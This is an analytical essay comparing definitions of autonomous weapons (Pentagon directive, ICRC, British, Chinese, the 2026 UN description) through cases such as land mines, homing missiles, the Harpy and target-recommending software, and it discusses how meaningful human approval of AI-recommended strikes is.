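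A weapon can do a great deal by itself without meeting this definition, which requires the weapon, rather than its crew, to choose the particular target it attacks. A homing missile steers itself after launch, and its crew may have no way to call it back. But the crew fires it at a particular ship or aircraft, and the missile can't stray far from that target because its seeker covers a narrow area and it can't circle for long in search of another.

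The Pentagon had adopted nearly the same test in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Air University, the US Air Force's academic institution, quotes the original definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The January 2023 version refers only to "an operator". The change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person, as the law professor Aurel Sari notes in a working paper (2026).

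The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sends many proposed weapons to senior officials for review. In comments for CNAS (2023), Scharre explains that one paragraph of the 2023 text prevents the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons with no limits on time or geography. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person can override it, but it treats a missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator as "semi-autonomous".

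According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The 2023 wording may therefore change, or may already have changed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions". Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* illustrates its view with an armed drone that flies itself to its destination while an operator watches through the camera, picks a target and decides to fire. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it uses AI to navigate. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know what type of target it is searching for, but not whom it will hit or when.

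### Definitions that require understanding or learning

Britain used to set a much higher standard. Its military doctrine, in versions from 2011 and 2017, described an autonomous system as capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of working out how to bring about the desired result. It called a machine automated if it followed rules to a predictable outcome. This was again the scale from "automatic" to "autonomous", with "autonomous" reserved for machines that could understand what a commander wanted. Britain could therefore truthfully say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, regardless of what its existing weapons did by themselves.

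In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI criticized this definition as "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked ministers to change it, but they declined. When a second Lords committee examined AI in weapons in 2023, it was surprised to find that the government had no working definition. Britain has since accepted a definition without the word "understanding". It joined the September 2026 consensus on a description of autonomous weapons and warmly welcomed the result, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

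In 2018, China proposed five criteria for autonomous weapons. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022, China used these features to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which stay under human control. China joined the 2026 consensus, although the agreed description doesn't require a weapon to learn or to be unstoppable.

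The British definition and China's last criterion both make autonomy depend partly on intelligence. The British definition requires a machine to be able to plan how to achieve somebody else's goal, which is close to what the CNAS primer calls intelligence. The Chinese criterion is closer to Wang's and Chollet's definitions of intelligence, which are about learning.

### The description of September 2026

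A group of governmental experts adopted the new description of lethal autonomous weapon systems on September 4, after three years of work. According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers any combination of weapons and other components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and no intervention by a human operator.

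The delegates argued for months about the word "identifying". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* calls it one of the most debated issues of a 2025 session, when the draft mentioned only selecting and engaging. The verbs are joined by "and", so adding "identifying" adds a condition, and a government might avoid the rule by having a person do a little of the identifying. If the verbs are joined by "or", each added verb broadens the definition instead. A bill in the US Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read by itself, that phrase would include an ordinary homing missile, which engages its target on its own.

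The words "capable of" make the description mainly a test of ability rather than permission. Before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's purpose is irrelevant and only its capability matters, according to a UN transcript. A missile defense system that can fire by itself would therefore seem to count even when its crew approves every shot. This is sensible for a treaty, because an inspector can examine a weapon but not the orders its crew will receive in a war.

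However, the description makes one exception based on how people use the weapon. It excludes a system that attacks a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", because the existing wording might let a person name a broad group and leave the weapon to choose within it. The chair kept the wording but recorded a narrow reading, under which personnel must themselves have identified a particular group, such as a formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets, such as tanks, the description still applies.

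Ireland still thought the exception was a loophole, because the operator's knowledge of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon is in the air. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 2 kilometers during a two-minute missile flight but could be 360 kilometers away after six hours. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack.

Sari's main criticism is that the description could include too much. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase is "operating together", and in a modern network the components that do so can change from one hour to the next. One sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it.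 Governments may then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that isn't a weapon. The chair told delegates on August 31 that the two phrases mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

### Four weapons

Four cases show what each definition covers: a land mine, a homing missile fired at a target its crew has chosen, the Harpy, and a system that recommends targets for a person to approve.

The Harpy is an Israeli flying munition that finds and attacks radars. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari, describes how it works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles and compares the signals it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defense radars. If one matches, it dives on the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that active enemy radars are lawful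 targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but the Harpy selects which radar to hit.

| Definition | Land mine | Homing missile | Harpy | Recommending system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2015 | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No, excluded by name | No | Yes | No |
| Red Cross | Yes, in a rudimentary form | No | Yes | No |
| British doctrine, 2017 | No | No | No | No |
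| China, 2018 | No | No | No | No |
| UN description, 2026 | Unclear | No | Yes | No, unless it can also attack without approval |

Land mines are hard to classify because of the word "select". A mine attacks whoever steps on it, and nobody knows in advance who that will be, so it fits the Red Cross's account well. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) also counts mines as autonomous weapons. But selecting usually means choosing between alternatives, and a pressure plate hardly identifies anything. The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition, under which an autonomous system composes its own courses of action, would also exclude mines. The classification matters little in practice because mines have their own treaties.

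The Harpy matters much more, because it is on the market and its classification depends on the definition used. It isn't intelligent by the CNAS primer's standard, since it does one narrow job by matching signals to a list. It chooses what to destroy, but it isn't autonomous by the British definition, because it can't understand a commander's intent, or by the Chinese definition, because it doesn't learn while it flies. The Chinese definition therefore excludes a weapon that China bought from Israel in the 1990s.

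### Where to set the threshold

Governments that own defensive weapons have reason to worry about a low threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. By 2015, at least 30 countries had systems that could shoot down incoming rockets and missiles without waiting for approval, because a large attack would overwhelm human operators. Crews supervise these systems and can physically disable them if they malfunction. But the systems select and engage targets, so they are autonomous weapons by Scharre's definition, and a ban on all weapons that meet it would remove defenses that protect cities.

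But a broad definition doesn't have to lead to a broad ban. The Red Cross (ICRC), whose definition is among the broadest, acknowledges in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. An ICRC official told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organization doesn't want to ban them all. It wants to ban those whose effects people can't predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

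The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

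China's 2018 criteria describe a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of circumstances. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict governments, and it would not cover the Harpy. A high threshold does have some merit, because a rule can be useful before anyone has built the weapon. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war, but unlike the weapon in China's criteria, those lasers were practical and some militaries were developing them.

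There is also a legal dispute about weapons like the Harpy. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but a Harpy's crew has no particular target to verify at launch. Sari points out that someone can know rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. The Red Cross says the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, which is realistic only with tight limits on targets, area and time.

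Sari replies that the final check can happen only after launch, so the machine has to perform it. If people had to make every legal judgment beforehand, nobody could lawfully use a weapon that picks its own targets, a position the Red Cross doesn't take. This objection is convincing for a crowded road but less so for a stretch of open sea that contains only warships, where a commander could reasonably judge every possible strike in advance.

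### Two more years of talks

The September text is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it, and that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The Red Cross had called requirements of this kind essential. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that governments had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours.

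The full conference met in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia had argued in September that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that they could reduce the harm done in war. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

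On November 21, the delegates compromised by agreeing to "develop" rules, because some of them objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They will write a text in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterward whether it is binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

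The governments have therefore agreed on a working description that covers weapons like the Harpy, but not on what to do about them. The description isn't final either. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on the understanding that the working description is only descriptive and doesn't predetermine later agreements.

### What the person approves

None of the six definitions covers a system that only recommends targets. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier UN draft would not apply to such software, although some people think the software raises similar legal and ethical concerns. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made this gap more urgent. American forces used Maven, software from Palantir that helps them find and choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped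 them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it is not known what part, if any, Maven played.

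A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI systems "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. Whether the first claim is true depends on what "select" means. If it means making the final choice, a person who approves each strike selects the targets. But Sari describes selection in NATO's procedures as a series of filters. Staff discover possible targets, gather information about them, test the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful and rank those that remain. If software does the early filtering, it has made much of the choice before an officer sees any targets.

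Suppose a system examines 10,000 buildings and recommends 20 as targets, and an officer rejects two. The officer has made 20 decisions and can prevent up to 20 mistakes, but the system has already dismissed the other 9,980 buildings and chosen what the officer sees about the 20. The definitions don't distinguish between an officer who spends an hour on each recommendation and checks recent photographs, which makes the approval a real safeguard, and one who spends 20 seconds on each, which makes it close to a formality.

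The speed of the Iran campaign doesn't show which case was closer to the truth. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be alarming if one officer approved them all, but twenty officers working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. Planners may also have studied many of the targets for months before the war.

In Sari's analysis, target verification has four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. If outdated intelligence was to blame at Minab, the failure was in judging reliability. An officer approving a strike can't correct that failure by carefully reviewing the recommendation unless it shows how old the information is.

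In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change. In the new version, which Bloomberg reviewed, the Pentagon says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A system in which AI initiates attacks would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own directive, even if a person were monitoring it.

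For systems that still wait for human approval, a military could test how effective that approval is. In an exercise, it could add 50 false targets, such as schools and clinics, to the system's recommendations. If the officers caught 48 of them, their approval would be a strong safeguard, but if they caught only five, the machine would be making most of the choices even with a human in the loop.
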